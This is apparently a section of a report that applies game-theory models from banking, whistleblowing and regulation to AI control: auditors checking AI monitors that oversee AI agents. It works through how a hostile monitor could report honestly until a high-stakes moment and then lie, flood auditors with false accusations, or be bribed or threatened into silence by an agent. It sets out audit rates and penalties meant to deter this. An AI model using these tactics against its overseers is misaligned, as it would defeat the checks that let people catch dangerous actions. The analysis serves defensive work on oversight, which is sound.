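So far the monitor has chosen each report afresh. Now suppose it can commit in advance to a reporting policy that the auditor knows. Economists call this Bayesian persuasion. *Bayesian Persuasion with Lie Detection* (Min and Ederer, 2025) adds a chance that the receiver, here the auditor, detects a lie.

Suppose 20 of 100 actions are dangerous, and an auditor stops any action that is at least 50% likely to be dangerous. The monitor's objective is to get as many actions stopped as possible. Without lie detection, its best policy is to accuse all 20 dangerous actions and 20 harmless ones. Half of the accusations are then true, so the auditor stops all 40 actions.

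Now suppose the auditor detects half of all false accusations. If the monitor doubles its false accusations to 40, the auditor dismisses 20 of them and again faces 40 accusations, half of them true. The auditor therefore stops as many harmless actions as before, even though detection has improved. The monitor can keep offsetting better detection in this way until the detection rate reaches 75%, when it is accusing all 80 harmless actions. Better detection helps the auditor only above that rate.

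The number of harmless actions the auditor still stops is a better measure of progress than the number of lies exposed. An auditor who counts exposed lies would see the number rise from 0 to 60 as detection improves to 75%, and might take this for progress.

The result depends on the monitor's ability to commit to a policy. Min and Ederer find that similar forces remain when commitment holds only some of the time, but better detection may then harm the receiver. It is unclear whether an AI monitor can commit in this sense. A model with frozen weights has a fixed policy, but the auditor would also need to know that policy, including how the monitor behaves in situations that tests have not covered.

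### Trust over many days

An auditor who deals with the same monitor every day can compare its past reports with the results of past audits. The hostile monitor that flagged 49 harmless actions would lose the auditor's trust by the end of the first day, so it might do better to report honestly for a while.

Suppose a successful lie is worth 1 to the monitor on an ordinary day and 20 on an important one, and that one day in twenty is important. The auditor believes the monitor until a lie comes to light, which happens the same evening, and never believes it again. The monitor values a gain tomorrow at 99% of the same gain today. If it waits for an important day before lying, the value *W* of its position at the start of any day satisfies

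*W* = 0.05 × 20 + 0.95 × 0.99*W*

so *W* is about 16.8. A lie on an ordinary day gains 1 and gives up a future worth 0.99*W*, or about 16.6, so the monitor tells the truth. On an important day the lie gains 20, which is more than 16.6, so it lies. On average it is honest for 19 days before that.

In Joel Sobel's theory of credibility, the receiver doesn't know whether the sender is a friend or an enemy. An enemy tells the truth while little is at stake so that the receiver will believe a later lie.

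A good record is evidence of honesty only if a hostile monitor would probably have spoiled it. Suppose the auditor starts with a 50% belief that the monitor is honest, and that a hostile one would lie on 40% of days. After a day on which audits confirm its reports, Bayes' rule gives

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 62.5%

and after ten such days the probability exceeds 99%. But if a hostile monitor would have been honest on all ten days, the probability is still 50%. Ten thousand confirmed reports on unimportant actions may therefore reveal less about the monitor than a single confirmed report on an action where a lie would have been valuable.

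False clearances are harder to deter because most are never discovered. Suppose the lie on an important day is a false clearance and the auditor has only a 4% chance of finding it, as in the earlier example of the monitor that hid one dangerous action in ten. The monitor can then usually lie and keep its reputation. Its position is worth about 83 instead of 17, but any lie worth more than about 3.3 is now worth the risk, compared with 16.6 before. The loss of trust is therefore a much weaker deterrent, and the auditor can't simply make up for this by reacting more strongly to accusations, because that also has limits when the agent can retaliate against the monitor.

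### Public inspections and the monitor's reputation

In these calculations the auditor's behaviour was fixed. *Mutual Reputation and Trust in a Repeated Sender–Receiver Game* (Lukyanov, 2025) lets both sides choose. In each period the sender tells the truth or deceives, and the receiver trusts or checks. The sender can see whether the receiver checked. In the basic version, a detected deception ends the relationship. Lukyanov has tax audits, certification and insurance fraud in mind, but the sender could equally be a monitor and the receiver an auditor.

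Each side has a reputation: λ is the auditor's probability that the monitor is of a type that is always honest, and μ is the monitor's probability that the auditor is of a type that always checks. A check that confirms a report raises λ by the rule used in the calculation above. A period in which the auditor trusts the monitor without checking leaves λ unchanged but reduces μ to zero, because an auditor who always checks would have checked.

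That last step is a problem for an auditor with a small budget. Someone who can audit only 50 actions in 1,000 can never build a reputation for auditing everything, so they have to rely entirely on how often they check.

The auditor checks while λ is below a cutoff λ* and trusts when λ is above it. Near the cutoff, both sides choose at random, for the same reason as in the inspection game.

The necessary rate of checking comes from the monitor's choice. Let *B* be its gain from a deception, δ the weight it gives to the next period relative to this one, and *V* the value of continuing after a check has confirmed its honesty. If the auditor checks with probability *p*, deceiving gains *B* now and loses δ*pV* on average, so the monitor is indifferent when *B* = δ*pV*. (Lukyanov's version of this condition subtracts a further term from *V*, which doesn't follow from the payoffs he lists, but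 his simplified benchmark arrives at the same rate.) At most, *V* is *B*/(1 − δ), the value of deceiving successfully in every later period. With that value,

*p* = (1 − δ)/δ

The checking rate is about 11% for δ = 0.9 and about 5% for δ = 0.95. It reaches 100% at δ = 0.5, so no amount of checking deters a monitor whose δ is lower than that. These rates are minimums, because a monitor whose future is worth less than the maximum has less to lose and must be checked more often. If each period is a single report and the monitor sends a thousand a day, δ could be very close to 1 and infrequent checks might be enough. But a monitor whose separate runs have no stake in one another has a δ of zero, so concern for its reputation can't deter it.

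For the cutoff itself, Lukyanov makes a further simplification. He assumes that a visible check reduces the probability of deception for one period, from σ to σ′, and that the auditor loses *B* from each successful deception. If a check costs *C*, the cutoff is

λ* = 1 − *C* / [(1 − δ)*B*(σ − σ′)]

With *B* = 40, *C* = 1, δ = 0.9 and a reduction in deception of 0.5, the auditor checks until the probability of honesty reaches 50%. If the cost of a check is halved, the auditor continues until it reaches 75%. One passage in the paper has the cutoff moving the other way, but the formula and a later section support this direction. The numbers depend on an assumed one-period effect, so the direction of the change is more reliable than its size.

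Lukyanov expects checks to become less frequent as a sender builds up a record of honesty, and he regards this as efficient. Every period in his model offers the same gain from deception, so the sender has no reason to save its lie for a more valuable opportunity. When some actions matter far more than others, reducing checks this way is also dangerous, because a monitor can report honestly until checks are rare and then lie about an important action. An auditor could reduce checks on routine actions as trust grows but keep checking the important ones as often as before.

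### Suspending a monitor, and checks that make mistakes

Ending the relationship after one detected lie may be impractical if the developer has no other monitor. Lukyanov also considers a suspension, in which the receiver checks every report for a fixed number of periods before returning to normal. He argues that a suitable suspension can support the same cutoffs as termination.

Suspension is likely to need more checks than termination, though. If deceiving later would still be worthwhile, a suspended monitor loses only part of its future value. With δ = 0.9, a ten-period suspension removes about 65% of that value, so the rate of checking needed for deterrence rises from 11% to 17%. With thirty periods the rate is 11.6%, close to the rate for termination. But a suspension that long would be very hard to sustain for an auditor with few audits, who must check everything while it lasts.

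The necessary rate is also higher when checks make mistakes. If a check detects only 80% of deceptions, the necessary rate under termination is 13.9%. A check can also wrongly find that an honest sender deceived, and Lukyanov distinguishes two ways of handling this error. If a review always corrects it, the rate stays at 13.9%. If any bad result ends the relationship, honesty protects the monitor less well, so a 5% chance of a false finding raises the rate to 14.8%.

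At that rate, an honest monitor would last about 135 periods before a false finding led to its dismissal. If each period is one report, that is less than a seventh of a day's work in the example. Automatic dismissal after one bad audit would therefore remove honest monitors soon after the developer installed them, so some kind of review seems necessary.

### When a helpful monitor makes things worse

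A monitor's information may fail to help even when the monitor isn't hostile. In *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026) construct a game in which a well-informed, helpful and honest AI leaves the person it advises worse off.

A defender faces a situation that is equally likely to be A or B. The defender can guess which it is or decline to guess. At the same time, an attacker chooses between two moves, L and R. In each cell below, the defender's payoff comes first.

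| | Attacker chooses L | Attacker chooses R |
|---|---|---|
| Defender guesses correctly | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Defender declines to guess | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |
| Defender guesses wrongly | −10, 0 | −10, 0 |

Without the AI, a guess is wrong half the time and far too risky, so the defender declines. The attacker's best response is R, and the defender gets 3.

Now there is also an AI that knows the situation and can tell the defender privately. Whatever the attacker does, a correct guess is worth 1 more to the defender than declining, so the AI always reveals the situation. The attacker knows that the AI is there and expects this. L is better than R for the attacker when the defender guesses correctly, so the attacker switches to L and the defender gets 2.

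The information itself is valuable, since the defender would have got 4 if the attacker had stayed with R. The loss comes from the attacker's response to a better-informed defender, and it occurs even though the AI never makes an error and the attacker never sees its message. Similarly, an agent that knows a capable monitor is present might choose a different kind of dangerous action that harms the auditor more, even when the monitor reports it correctly.

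Public reports can do more damage. In another of their games, the defender is equally likely to be strong or weak, and the attacker doesn't know which. Without the AI, the attacker chooses a minor attack as a compromise, and the defender gets a payoff of 2. An AI that can prove the defender's strength does so whenever the defender is strong, which deters the attack and raises the payoff to 3. But the attacker then takes silence as a sign of weakness and launches a major attack, which leaves the defender with −10. The defender's average payoff falls from 2 to −3.5. Similarly, if an agent could read a monitor's reports about how closely the auditor was checking, silence on a busy day might reveal that the auditor was checking less closely.

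Mattsson and colleagues designed both games to show that such losses are possible, and the games don't indicate how common the losses are. Both also need payoffs that are not zero-sum. The defender in the first game loses because the attacker cares about something other than harming the defender. If the defender guesses correctly, the attacker does better with L, although R would give the defender 2 more. If the defender declines, the attacker prefers R, which also suits the defender.

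In each game, the AI could restore the original payoff by committing in advance to say nothing. Without that commitment, staying silent doesn't work, because the AI gains by speaking once it knows the situation, and the attacker knows this.

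## False accusations

An accusation can be false for two different reasons. A monitor that the developer penalises for missing dangers may accuse actions it rates as probably harmless, because clearing them would be riskier for it. A monitor that gains from an accusation, or from the auditor's response to it, may accuse an action it has identified as harmless. Both produce many false alarms, but reducing the penalty for misses would help only with the first.

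### Penalising a monitor for misses

In a simplified version of the first case, a monitor loses *c* whenever it accuses and *F* whenever it clears an action that turns out to be dangerous. If the monitor assigns probability *s* to an action being dangerous, its expected loss from clearing the action is *sF*, so it accuses whenever *s* exceeds *c*/*F*. With *c* = 1, raising *F* from 10 to 100 lowers this threshold from 10% to 1%.

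Suppose the monitor's suspicion is 40% for 20 of the day's 1,000 actions. On average, 8 of those 20 are dangerous. Its suspicion is 2% for another 80, which include an average of 1.6 dangerous actions. The remaining 900 include an average of 0.4. The auditor can audit 50 actions and cannot tell a strong accusation from a weak one.

| | *F* = 10 | *F* = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Accusations | 20 | 100 |
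| Dangerous actions among them | 8 | 9.6 |
| Share of accusations that are true | 40% | 9.6% |
| Dangerous actions the auditor finds | 8.1 | 4.8 |

With the heavier penalty, the monitor accuses more of the dangerous actions, but the auditor finds far fewer of them. This happens only because the accusations all look alike. If the monitor also reported its true level of suspicion, the auditor would check the 20 strong cases first and then 30 of the weak ones, and would find 8.6 dangerous actions. An AI monitor could easily attach a score to each accusation, but the auditor would need a reason to believe the scores.

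### Takáts's model of banks that cry wolf

Takáts (2006), in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"*, modelled this effect for banks that must report suspected money laundering. The bank is the monitor, its customers' transactions are the actions, and a government agency is the auditor. The model has five steps:

1. A transaction is money laundering with probability α, and otherwise legitimate.
2. The bank decides whether to pay *m* to monitor it. If it does, it sees a high or a low signal, which is right with probability δ.
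3. A bank that has monitored the transaction can report it at a cost of *c*. A bank that hasn't cannot report, because a report requires details.
4. The government sees only whether there is a report. It then chooses the probability *I* with which it will discover the truth, at a cost of *kI*².
5. If the government uncovers laundering that the bank did not report, it fines the bank *F*. It never fines a bank for reporting a legitimate transaction.

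Prosecuting a case of laundering undoes part of the harm. If this is worth *v* to the government and a transaction has probability *q* of being laundering, the government's best choice is to investigate it with probability *I* = *qv*/2*k*. With *v* = 200 and *k* = 100, *I* = *q*, so the probability that the government investigates a transaction equals the probability that the transaction is laundering.

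Now let 10% of transactions be laundering, let the signal be right 90% of the time, and let *m* and *c* both be 1. A high signal then means a 50% chance of laundering and a low signal a 1.2% chance. For 1,000 transactions, 100 of them laundering, the model gives these averages:

| Fine | What the bank does | Reports | Cases prosecuted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Does not monitor | 0 | 10 |
| 2,000 | Monitors, and reports high signals | 180 | 45 |
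| 10,000 | Monitors, and reports everything | 1,000 | 10 |

In all three rows, the government discovers the truth about 100 transactions on average, so the difference in prosecutions depends only on which transactions those are. When the bank reports every transaction, the government knows no more than when the bank reports none.

The fine has to be large enough to make the bank monitor. Monitoring costs 1.18 per transaction, including the reports that follow from it. It lets the bank report transactions that are laundering and give a high signal, which make up 9% of the total. Each of these has a 1.22% chance of bringing a fine if unreported, so the fine must be at least 1.18/(0.09 × 0.0122), or about 1,075.

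The fine must also be small enough that the bank stays silent after a low signal. A silent bank pays the fine only if the transaction is laundering (1.2%) and the government uncovers it without a report (also 1.2%). The expected fine is about 0.00015*F*, which exceeds the cost of a report once *F* passes 6,724.

Prosecutions therefore rise with the fine at first and later fall back to where they started, which Takáts calls an information Laffer curve. An excessive fine is worse than none, because the bank then pays for monitoring and reports from which the government learns nothing, so a government that is unsure of the right fine should err on the low side. Takáts argues that Becker's argument for heavy penalties does not apply because the bank is an informant, not the criminal.

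### Lower fines and reporting fees

Takáts's first remedy is to reduce the fine. He also suggests a safe harbour, a period in which the authorities promise not to fine banks that have reported well. Another remedy is to charge a fee for each report, because every report makes the others less informative and the bank has no reason to take this into account. In the example, a fee of 1 doubles the cost of reporting and raises the upper limit on the fine from 6,724 to 13,448, so a fine of 10,000 no longer leads the bank to report everything. The government could return the fees to the banks as a group without weakening the incentive.

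The fine should fall when laundering becomes more harmful. The government then investigates more, including transactions without a report, so the same fine puts more pressure on the bank to report. If the benefit of a prosecution rises by half, the upper limit on the fine drops to about 4,480. A fine of 5,000, which worked well before, would now make the bank report everything. A developer might make this mistake by raising the penalty for misses when the agent becomes more dangerous and the auditor is already checking more.

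Some fee may be unavoidable. With these probabilities, if monitoring costs the bank more than 7.2 times as much as reporting, no fine can produce the best result on its own, because any fine large enough to make the bank monitor also makes it report everything. An AI monitor is likely to be in this position, because reading a long record of an agent's work takes computation, while adding an accusation at the end takes almost none. A developer who penalises misses would then have to penalise accusations as well.

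### Evidence from banks

Takáts compared his predictions with American data. Fines and restitution for money laundering rose sixfold between 1996 and 2001, and FinCEN, the agency that receives the reports, raised its fines from $0.1 million in 2002 to $35 million in 2004. Reports from banks and other depository institutions grew by about 20,000 a year between 1997 and 2000 and by about 45,000 a year between 2001 and 2004. But prosecutions declined after peaking in 1999, while estimates of the amount of laundering barely changed. FinCEN complained of "defensive filing", in which banks report transactions whether or not they look suspicious.

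This fits the model, but it compares national totals with no control group. Prosecutions may have fallen for other reasons, such as a change in prosecutors' priorities, and the decline began before FinCEN issued its first fines.

Italian data allow a better test. Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019), in *The impact of anti-money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting*, followed 736 banks through 2012 and 2013, of which the authorities inspected 325. They compared the change in reporting at inspected banks with the change at similar banks that were not inspected. Inspections raised the number of reports by about 18%. Nearly all of the increase came from banks that the authorities later took action against, such as by issuing a reprimand or proposing a fine.

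The Italian financial intelligence unit rates each report's risk from 0 to 5. After an inspection, a bank filed about 1.6 more low-risk reports and 1.7 more high-risk ones per quarter, and the share of high-risk reports did not change detectably. If banks had only been filing more unnecessary reports, that share should have fallen. By the banks' own ratings, however, high-risk reports increased by 17% and low-risk ones by 7%. Gara and colleagues suggest that the banks may have become better at recognising risk, or may have wanted to look as if they had.

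The authorities did not choose banks for inspection at random, so the two groups may have differed in ways that the matching missed. The result is also compatible with Takáts's model, in which more pressure improves reporting until the fine passes an upper limit, because fines for Italian banks may have been below that limit. More reports with the same share of high-risk cases also do not help an agency that can investigate only a fixed number and picks them at random. It would find as many serious cases as before and leave more reports unread.

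Dalla Pellegrina, Di Maio and colleagues (2022), in *Are Bankers "Crying Wolf"?*, reached a less favourable conclusion about Italy. They studied 2009 to 2012, after it had replaced fixed reporting criteria with banks' own judgement of risk, a change meant to reduce useless reports. Their regressions suggest that false reports probably increased. They also conclude that banks missed less laundering, but this inference rests on their theoretical model because missed laundering is not observed.

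The two Italian results can be reconciled. If reports increase by 18% and the useful share stays the same, the number of useless reports also increases by 18%.

The model in the later paper also gives a reason to tolerate false reports. As in Polinsky and Shavell's analysis, deterrence depends on how much guilt raises a person's chance of being reported. Suppose the evidence against each customer is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of +1 for launderers and −1 for everyone else. A bank that reports everything above 0 reports 84% of launderers and 16% of innocent customers, a difference of 68 percentage points. If it reports only evidence above 1, it reports 50% and 2%, a difference of 48 points. If 10% of customers launder money, the stricter rule cuts the bank's errors from 16% of cases to 7% but weakens deterrence.

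This argument assumes that the authority receiving the reports dismisses every false one and never runs out of capacity. An auditor with 50 audits cannot meet that assumption. Lowering the threshold too far also weakens deterrence in the model. At a threshold of −1, the bank reports 98% of launderers but also half of the innocent, so the difference between the two rates falls back to 48 points.

The Netherlands is the main case in which reports became fewer and better. Gara and colleagues describe a study by Unger and van Waarden (2009) that compares how the Netherlands and the United States responded to the same move towards judgement of risk. Only the Dutch reports became more informative, while American banks mostly sent more reports. Unger and van Waarden point to the Dutch supervisors' preference for educating banks over punishing them harshly. That agrees with Takáts's advice to lower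 fines, but the two countries differ in too many other ways for the comparison to isolate the effect of fines.

### When accusations wait for human review

The bank in Takáts's model reports on customers whose behaviour is fixed. An agent that responds to enforcement can make a flood of accusations more damaging. Jin, Sokol and Wagman (2026), in *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring*, model a firm that can change the form of a violation after the regulator detects and punishes it, so that the regulator has to detect the new form. *Adaptive Antitrust Agency Enforcement and the Use of AI* describes how, in practice, firms could use algorithms to change the technical form of collusion while keeping prices just as high.

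In the model's three kinds of equilibrium, the firm complies from the start, violates until the regulator recognises the violation and then stops, or keeps redesigning the violation indefinitely. Better AI monitoring can move the firm from endless redesign to stopping once it is caught, but only if the regulator's investment passes a threshold. Below that threshold, more monitoring may produce more cases without reducing the total harm.

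A simplified example shows why there is a threshold. Suppose an agent gains 1 for each day it violates, loses 2 each time the auditor catches it, and loses another 3 whenever it has to find a new method. If the daily chance of detection is 10%, each new method lasts ten days on average, so the agent gains 10, loses 5, and keeps going. The auditor handles about 37 cases a year. At 15%, a method lasts less than seven days on average, which is still worthwhile, so the agent still violates every day and the auditor handles 55 cases a year. Only above 20% would the agent lose more than it gains from a new method, so it stops at the first detection.

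If the firm uses AI to make redesign cheaper, the threshold rises. With a redesign cost of 1 instead of 3, the auditor in the example would need a detection rate above 33%.

Jin and colleagues add that when humans have too little capacity to review everything the AI flags, the rate of false positives matters as much as the intensity of detection. In the earlier example, the heavier penalty raised the number of accusations from 20 to 100 and lowered the auditor's chance of finding a given dangerous action from about 80% to 48%. A drop like this could push detection below the threshold and weaken deterrence, even though the monitor had become more sensitive.

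Human reviewers may also become more selective as accusations accumulate. *Queue & AI* (2026) models people who check AI outputs while other tasks wait. Each check delays those tasks, so as the queue grows, reviewers require a higher probability of error before they check an output. This threshold is lower when a missed error does more harm or when review is more effective. The outputs in the model are ordinary work, not accusations, but if the same holds for accusations, a monitor could make a weak but true accusation less likely to be reviewed by adding many false ones.

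### Accusations that benefit the accuser

The second cause of false accusations is that the accuser can gain from them. Chassang and Padró i Miquel, for instance, allow for malicious monitors. In *Whistleblower Protection*, Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider (2020) tested a related case, in which the accuser gains legal protection. Critics of whistleblower laws worry that, because an employer may not dismiss a whistleblower, employees who expect to lose their jobs will report invented wrongdoing.

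In the experiment, 648 people in Hamburg each played 30 rounds of one version of the game. An employer could misbehave, gaining 50 points but harming a third party. An employee saw whether the employer misbehaved and could file a true or false report. A prosecutor saw only the report and decided whether to investigate, and investigations always revealed the truth. The employer could then dismiss the employee. Half of the employees were less productive than a replacement would be, so they could expect dismissal unless something protected them.

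Mechtenberg and colleagues varied what an employee had to do to gain protection. Each pair of figures in the table gives the reporting rate of low-productivity employees, then that of high-productivity employees.

| Protection | Reports when the employer misbehaved | Reports when the employer did not | Share of reports that were true | Prosecutors who investigated a report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
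| None | 76%, 64% | 23%, 14% | 71% | 93% |
| For any report | 97%, 89% | 81%, 38% | 58% | 65% |
| If the prosecutor investigates | 90%, 81% | 72%, 27% | 54% | 79% |
| If the investigation confirms the report | 92%, 80% | 19%, 5% | 76% | 79% |

Protecting employees who made any report, whether true or false, increased true reports as intended, but it increased false ones much more. Employers did not misbehave any less, and because prosecutors investigated fewer reports, 38% of misbehaviour went undetected, compared with 29% when employees had no protection.

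The size of the gain also mattered. In another pair of treatments, a replacement was no more productive than the weaker employees, so employers had less reason to dismiss them. False reports by those employees fell from 23% to 6% without protection and from 81% to 61% with protection.

The prosecutors' behaviour is harder to explain. A prosecutor who investigated lost 10 points if there was misbehaviour and 20 if there was not. One who did not investigate lost 20 points if there was misbehaviour and none otherwise. Investigating therefore lost fewer points on average only when the probability of misbehaviour exceeded two-thirds. With protection for any report, 58% of reports were true, so prosecutors who cared only about their own points should have ignored them all. Yet 65% investigated, perhaps out of concern for the third party.

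When protection required confirmation, 76% of reports were true and investigating was clearly the better choice. Yet prosecutors investigated less often than they had without protection, even though reports had been slightly less reliable then. Mechtenberg and colleagues conclude that false reports cannot fully explain this caution, and suggest that prosecutors may underestimate the reliability of reports whenever protection exists. Similarly, an auditor who knows that a monitor once had a reason to accuse falsely might keep discounting its accusations after the developer has removed that reason.

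An earlier version of the paper, *Whistle-Blower Protection* (2017), was more favourable to protection that requires confirmation. It found less misbehaviour, and less of it undetected, under that rule than under protection for any report. The revision compares the rule with protection that requires only an investigation, to isolate the effect of removing false reports, and finds no improvement in detection. The drop in false reports is large in both comparisons, so it is the safer result to rely on.

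### Penalties for false accusations

Whistleblower laws rarely penalise false accusations. According to Mechtenberg and colleagues, American laws such as the Sarbanes-Oxley Act require only a reasonable belief that wrongdoing has occurred, and sanctions for unfounded claims are usually mild or absent because lawmakers do not want to deter whistleblowers. *Whistleblowing*, a legal and economic survey by Bigus and Momsen (2023), finds that protection reduces the harm whistleblowers suffer but may encourage claims without merit.

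Such a penalty would also deter some true accusations, as the simplified monitor from the start of this section illustrates. Suppose the monitor still loses 1 for each accusation and 100 for each miss, and also loses *P* for each false accusation. If the truth about every action eventually comes out, the monitor accuses when its suspicion exceeds (1 + *P*)/(100 + *P*).

| Penalty for a false accusation | Suspicion needed | Accusations | Dangerous actions among them |
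|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 100 | 9.6 |
| 10 | 10% | 20 | 8 |
| 100 | 50.5% | 0 | 0 |

A penalty of 10 prevents 78.4 false accusations a day but also 1.6 true ones, which is a good trade for an auditor with 50 audits. With a penalty of 100, the monitor makes no accusations at all, even though 40% of its strongest suspicions had been correct. Treating false accusations and missed dangers as equally bad therefore works poorly when dangers are rare and hard to recognise.

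In practice, audits expose most false accusations but few misses, which makes the monitor even less willing to report. If the auditor discovers only 4% of misses, the expected penalty for a miss is 4 instead of 100. Without a penalty for false accusations, the monitor would accuse at 25% suspicion and still report the 20 strong cases. With the penalty of 10 that worked well before, it would need to be 79% sure before accusing, so it would report nothing. A developer who sets the two penalties needs to consider how likely the auditor is to discover each kind of error as well as how harmful each is.

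A penalty for false accusations has a different effect on a monitor that gains from interventions. Such a monitor has a reason to accuse harmless actions as well as dangerous ones, so the penalty deters only its false accusations. But the auditor may not know which kind of monitor sent the report, and a penalty large enough to deter a malicious monitor can also stop an honest but uncertain one from reporting. Storing the evidence that the monitor saw might help. In Takáts's model nobody can later reconstruct what the bank knew, whereas a developer can often keep the full record and penalise only accusations that the record did not support. Judging that record would still take audit time.

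The experiment suggests a gentler approach: withholding the accuser's gain until an investigation has confirmed the accusation. Compared with protection that required only an investigation, this cut false reports by low-productivity employees from 72% to 19%, while their true reports stayed at about 90%. An auditor could similarly intervene only after an audit has confirmed the danger. A malicious monitor would then gain nothing by accusing an innocent agent, and honest monitors could still report suspicions that turn out to be wrong without penalty. However, when accusations outnumber audits, the auditor must let some dangerous actions continue until they can be audited. The employees in the experiment also knew for certain whether their employer had misbehaved, and the investigations were always accurate.

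Waiting for confirmation does not discourage a monitor that accuses to use up the audit budget, since it gains from the audit itself. A limit on accusations would keep it from using up the whole budget. If the monitor may send only 20 a day, at least 30 of the 50 audits remain for actions it did not accuse. An honest monitor would use its 20 accusations on its strongest suspicions and lose little on an ordinary day, but on a day with 40 strong suspicions it would have to leave out half of them.

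## True accusations withheld

A limit on accusations does not stop a monitor from making too few, as when a production engineer hides a worker's faulty pieces in return for a favour. Tirole built his theory of hierarchies on such deals. If a report would harm the agent more than it would benefit the monitor, both can gain by agreeing to hide the evidence.

Suppose a guilty agent would lose 10 from an accusation and the monitor would gain 4. Both are better off if the agent instead gives the monitor a favour worth between 4 and 10 for staying silent. The auditor can remove this temptation by raising the monitor's reward for a true accusation to 10, because the agent would not gain by offering a favour worth more than that.

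Tirole expected such coalitions to make supervisors look less hard and report less of what they find. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) separates these effects. In one kind of collusion, the supervisor and the agent agree to misreport what the supervisor found. In the other, the agent pays the supervisor not to look. The auditor receives a clearance either way, but a monitor that never looked has no hidden evidence for anyone to discover later.

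### A threat in place of a bribe

An agent with nothing to offer may still be able to threaten. Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2014), in *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistle-blowing*, model an agent that uses retaliation to keep a monitor quiet. (The journal version appeared in 2019 as *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing*.) The moves are as follows:

1. The auditor announces two probabilities of intervening: *p*₁ after an accusation and *p*₀ after a clearance.
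2. The agent decides whether to misbehave, and tells the monitor how severely it will retaliate if the auditor intervenes. The severity is *r*.
3. The monitor, which knows what the agent did, accuses or clears it.
4. The auditor intervenes with the announced probability.
5. If the auditor intervened, the agent retaliates as it said it would.

The agent never sees the report, only whether the auditor intervenes, so its threat can depend only on that. An intervention could be an audit that, if it confirms misconduct, leads to restrictions on the agent.

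The paper's main example uses these payoffs:

| Event | Agent | Monitor |
|---|---|---|
| The agent misbehaves | +5 | no effect on its report |
| Intervention against a guilty agent the monitor accused | −10 | +4 |
| Intervention against a guilty agent the monitor cleared | −10 | +1 |
| Intervention against an innocent agent | 0 | −2 |
| Retaliation of severity *r* | −20*r* | −*r* |

If the monitor always told the truth, the auditor could intervene after every accusation and never after a clearance. Misconduct would then give the agent a net loss of 5, so the agent would behave and the auditor would never need to intervene.

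This rule is useless if the monitor responds to threats. The agent misbehaves and threatens retaliation slightly above 4. Accusing the agent would now leave the monitor with less than the 0 it gets from a clearance, so the monitor clears the agent. No intervention follows, and the agent never has to carry out its threat. It keeps the full gain of 5, and the auditor sees a spotless record. The agent loses nothing by making the threat because, under this rule, only an accusation can cause an intervention, so an intervention would tell the agent that the monitor had accused it.

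### The highest ratio that keeps reports honest

If the auditor sometimes intervenes after a clearance too, silence no longer protects the monitor completely, and the agent sometimes has to pay for the retaliation it promised. Let *R* = *p*₁/*p*₀ be the responsiveness ratio. The monitor accuses a guilty agent if

*p*₁(4 − *r*) ≥ *p*₀(1 − *r*), or equivalently *r* ≤ (4*R* − 1)/(*R* − 1)

The agent therefore needs a threat just above (4*R* − 1)/(*R* − 1) to silence the monitor. This threshold is close to 4 when the ratio is high and rises as the ratio falls. The next table keeps the intervention rate after an accusation at 50%, so an agent that lets the monitor accuse it loses 5 on average in every case.

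| Rate after a clearance | Ratio | Severity needed for silence | Agent's average loss if it silences the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | infinite | 4.00 | 0 |
| 0.5% | 100 | 4.03 | 0.5 |
| 2.5% | 20 | 4.16 | 2.3 |
| 5.2% | 9.7 | 4.35 | 5.0 |
| 10% | 5 | 4.75 | 10.5 |
| 25% | 2 | 7.00 | 37.5 |

The agent silences the monitor only if this costs less than being accused. The two losses are equal when

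10*R* = 10 + 20(4*R* − 1)/(*R* − 1)

which simplifies to *R*² − 10*R* + 3 = 0. The solution above 1 is *R* = 5 + √22, or about 9.7. At any higher ratio a guilty agent keeps the monitor quiet, and at any lower one it lets the monitor report.

The auditor can now choose the two rates. An accused agent must lose at least the 5 it gained, so 10*p*₁ = 5 and *p*₁ is 50%. When agents behave, every intervention follows a clearance, so the auditor wants *p*₀ as low as the ratio allows, which is 50%/9.7, or about 5.2%. The paper plots the example and gives the general formulas, from which the ratio and the two rates are calculated here.

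At these rates, the agent behaves, the monitor truthfully clears it, and nobody retaliates. The auditor intervenes against about 52 of every 1,000 innocent actions, slightly more than the 50 audits a day in the running example.

Ignoring half of all accusations looks strange, and in this example it prevents very few interventions. If the auditor acts on every accusation, the agent still behaves as long as the auditor also intervenes after at least 5.4% of clearances. At that minimum, the auditor intervenes in 54 of every 1,000 innocent actions instead of 52. Chassang and Padró i Miquel suggest that a government might prefer to act on every complaint so that nobody suspects it of protecting the corrupt.

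But the two policies differ if the auditor has underestimated the agent's gain. Acting on every accusation and on 5.4% of clearances gives a ratio of almost 19, so an agent that gains 6 from misconduct would misbehave and silence the monitor. With rates of 50% and 5.3%, the ratio is below 9.7, so the same agent would still misbehave, but the monitor would report it and the auditor would learn that the rates were too low.

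### Giving the monitor cover

Interventions after clearances give the monitor plausible deniability, since any intervention might have happened without an accusation. Organisations more often try to protect informants by keeping reports anonymous. Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2014), in a revision of *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing*, argue that anonymity does little when only a few people could have known about the misconduct. If two police officers are on patrol and one misbehaves, the other is the only possible source of a report. They cite experiments by Kaplan and colleagues in which anonymous channels did not make people more willing to report. An AI agent that knows it has only one monitor can likewise identify the source of an accusation.

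An anecdote from British accounting fits the theory. Until 2004 the Financial Reporting Review Panel, which examined the accounts of listed companies, investigated only after a complaint. From 2004 it also selected between 180 and 270 companies a year on its own initiative. Complaints rose from an average of 4 a year to about 50. A company's own auditor is often the best-placed informant, and under the old policy any investigation would have suggested that the auditor had complained. Chassang and Padró i Miquel don't treat this as proof, partly because Europe was unifying its accounting standards during the same years.

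The cover fails if the agent can tell why an intervention happened. Suppose the auditor goes straight to the suspicious file after an accusation but checks files at random after a clearance. An agent that can tell the difference can threaten to retaliate only after accusations. If the monitor stays silent, the agent then loses nothing beyond the intervention itself, and the 5.2% rate no longer deters it. The general version of the model allows for such leaks. In practice, an AI auditor's team would need to make audits after clearances look the same to the agent as audits after accusations.

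The auditor must also credibly commit to the announced rates, even though intervening against a cleared agent seems wasteful at the time. Chassang and Padró i Miquel propose building the randomness into the monitor's report. The monitor privately picks one of two lotteries, which produce the recommendation "intervene" with probabilities *p*₁ and *p*₀. The auditor sees only the outcome and always follows it.

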